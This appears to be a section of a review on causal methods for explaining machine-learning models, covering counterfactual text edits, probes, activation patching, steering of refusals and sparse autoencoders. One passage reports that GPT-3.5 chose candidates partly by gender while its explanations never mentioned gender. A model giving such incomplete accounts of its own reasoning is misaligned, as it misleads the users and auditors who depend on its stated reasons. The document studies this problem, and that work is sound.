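Edits by language models had beaten matching on CEBaB, but they did worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think the earlier result mostly reflected how well language models imitate human editors. Another reason may be that LIBERTy's edits follow equations the language model did not have. In the job data, gender affects an applicant's qualifications only through features such as education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore change their education too, and the language model had to guess by how much. Matching had an advantage because it used texts generated from the same equations.

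The benchmark therefore measures only one kind of effect. An employer testing whether a model reacts to gender itself would change the gender in the text and keep the education fixed. A researcher asking how the prediction would differ if the applicant had grown up as a man instead of a woman would let the education change too. The model can process either version, but writing the second requires a causal model of applicants' lives.

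Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edited prompts to check the reasons language models give for their answers. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders without changing the rest of the text, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

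To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues had a language model change or remove one piece of information at a time. They then calculated the correlation between how much each piece affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it. A score of 1 means the two agree perfectly.

| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
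| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. For GPT-3.5 on social bias, the plausible range was 0.42 to 1. All three models are also well behind current ones. The evidence that stated reasons can be incomplete is stronger than the evidence about which model gives the best reasons.

The method assumes that each piece of information can change separately, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when pieces are correlated. For example, if a medical question states that a patient is pregnant and also mentions a prenatal visit, removing either statement alone may not change the model's answer. As with near-duplicate features, a researcher has to notice the overlap and test the two together.

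### What a model contains and what it uses

An analyst with access to a neural network can also read or overwrite its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. To find out whether the activations contain information about a feature, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from them.

A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model that rates reviews has two activations, h₁ for sentiment and h₂ for topic, and outputs h₁. A probe can read the topic perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ does not affect the output. If topic and sentiment are correlated, a probe can also partly read the topic from h₁. Changing h₁ affects the output, but this does not mean that the model uses the topic.

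Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make the same point about refusals in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). A layer's activations may predict when a language model refuses a request because they cause the refusal, or because something computed earlier produces both the activations and the refusal. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a fixed direction to the activations, much as Bender and colleagues do with images.

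### Why a successful edit does not identify the mechanism

Suppose patching some activations makes a model refuse. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the edit affects refusals on the tested prompts. They object when researchers claim to have found *the* mechanism of refusal, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same result.

Experiments that change one variable at a time can mislead when a model has a backup mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever h₁ or h₂ equals 1. If both are 0, setting either one to 1 produces a refusal, so each looks like the mechanism. If both are 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. Researchers have to change both to see how they work together, and a large network has too many combinations of activations to test them all.

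Bender and colleagues saw signs of such redundancy in the model that represents their images. Removing the direction for a spurious feature and retraining a simple classifier eliminated 23 percent of the classifier's error on the celebrity photographs, compared with 71 percent when they trained it on edited pictures. They think the representation spreads a feature over several directions, so removing one leaves the others.

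An edit can work through a route that the model never normally uses. Suppose a feature c is either −1 or 1, the activations are h₁ = c, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = c, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output normally depends on c only through h₃, because h₁ is not used and h₂ is always 0.

Now an analyst patches the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. For an input with c = −1, these activations are (−1, 0). In the other run, c = 1 and they are (1, 0). To match the other run along the chosen direction, the patch adds 1 to both of the first run's activations, which gives (0, 1). The output rises from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is what the model returns when c = 1. The edit worked only because it gave h₂ a value that no real input produces, yet it makes the direction look like the place where the model gets c. Marginal Shapley values can mislead for a similar reason when they combine features in impossible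 ways.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues that found misleading patches in real language models. Patching the direction that appeared correct had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that would rule out such cases. For patching, two of these assumptions are that the edited parts account for every route to the output and that the edit does not activate an unused route.

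None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score on a test of the explanation as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these numbers do not show how common the practice is. They also found no such section in 30 other papers, but the two people who assessed those papers saw little more than the titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention one.

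Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That judgment depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use non-causally.

### When sentiment and topic always change together

Before testing an internal feature, researchers have to decide which combination of activations represents it. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately and still be the wrong one. For example, if s is sentiment and t is topic, s and t contain the same information as s + t and s − t, so either pair allows perfect reconstruction.

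Preferring descriptions that use few directions narrows the choice but does not guarantee a unique answer. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Causal representation learning typically assumes that unknown variables, such as s and t, generate the data through an unknown function. Researchers look for conditions under which the data identify those variables, except for their order and scale. These conditions usually include having data in which different variables have changed.

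One method that Joshi and colleagues describe learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few features. Suppose some pairs differ only in sentiment, s, and others only in topic, t. When only sentiment differs, s changes and t does not, but s + t and s − t both change. Describing the pairs with s and t therefore takes fewer changes, so a method that selects the description with the fewest changes will select that one.

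If every positive text is about restaurants and every negative one is about airlines, sentiment (s) and topic (t) always change together. When both rise by 1, s + t rises by 2 and s − t stays the same. The mixed description now needs only one change, so the method selects s + t, which is neither sentiment nor topic. An analyst can still overwrite this internal feature and see the output change, but the result does not show whether the model responds to sentiment or to topic.

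This is the problem of correlated features again, but inside the model. It is often easier to solve in a model than in the world, because someone can write a positive review of an airline and run the model on it. But they must first suspect that the topic matters, and they must be able to produce the missing case. Producing one is much harder for X-rays or gene activity than for reviews.

### Judging methods by their results

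Some researchers think interpretability does not need such guarantees. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge methods by whether they succeed at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several successes, including steering models to refuse requests and using concepts from a chess program to help grandmasters improve.

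Bender and colleagues' repairs show what this approach can achieve. In the fireboat test, they had trained the classifier to associate fireboats with jets of water. After they found this shortcut and retrained the classifier with edited pictures, its accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on images without a jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on images with one. The larger gain on images without a jet is what one would expect if the repair had reduced the classifier's reliance on the jet. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the edited direction was the model's only representation of water.

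Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task may not carry over to new conditions. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. Knowing what can be determined from the data would help researchers predict such failures.

A pragmatist can answer that researchers could test the method under the new conditions, and that guarantees also depend on assumptions someone has to check. This seems sufficient for repairing a classifier when the important conditions are known, but it is less reassuring for a safety claim about prompts that nobody has tested directly. How much detail is needed also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding a group of related features, while changing one fact a model knows requires separating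 it from the others.

### Questions that still need a graph

Experiments can show whether an edit to the input changes a model's output, without a causal graph of the world. Repeating the edit on many inputs gives its average effect across them. This is often enough for an auditor who wants to know whether ink in a photograph raises a predicted cancer risk or whether a hiring model responds to an entry for gender. The auditor still has to check that the edit changed nothing else important, which is easier for a table entry than for a photograph.

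A graph is necessary when the edit is meant to represent a real-world change that has other effects, such as a better-paid job that also increases a loan applicant's savings.

The graph is also necessary when the question is about the label. Toker and colleagues could compare a model's response with the effect on the true label because they had written the equations for both the features and the label. In their job data, changing an applicant's age had an effect of 0.91 on the label but only 0.36 on GPT-4o's prediction, measured as the total change in the probabilities of the possible ratings. With real applicants, researchers could still measure the effect on the prediction by editing texts, but they would need causal knowledge or an experiment on people to find the effect on the label.
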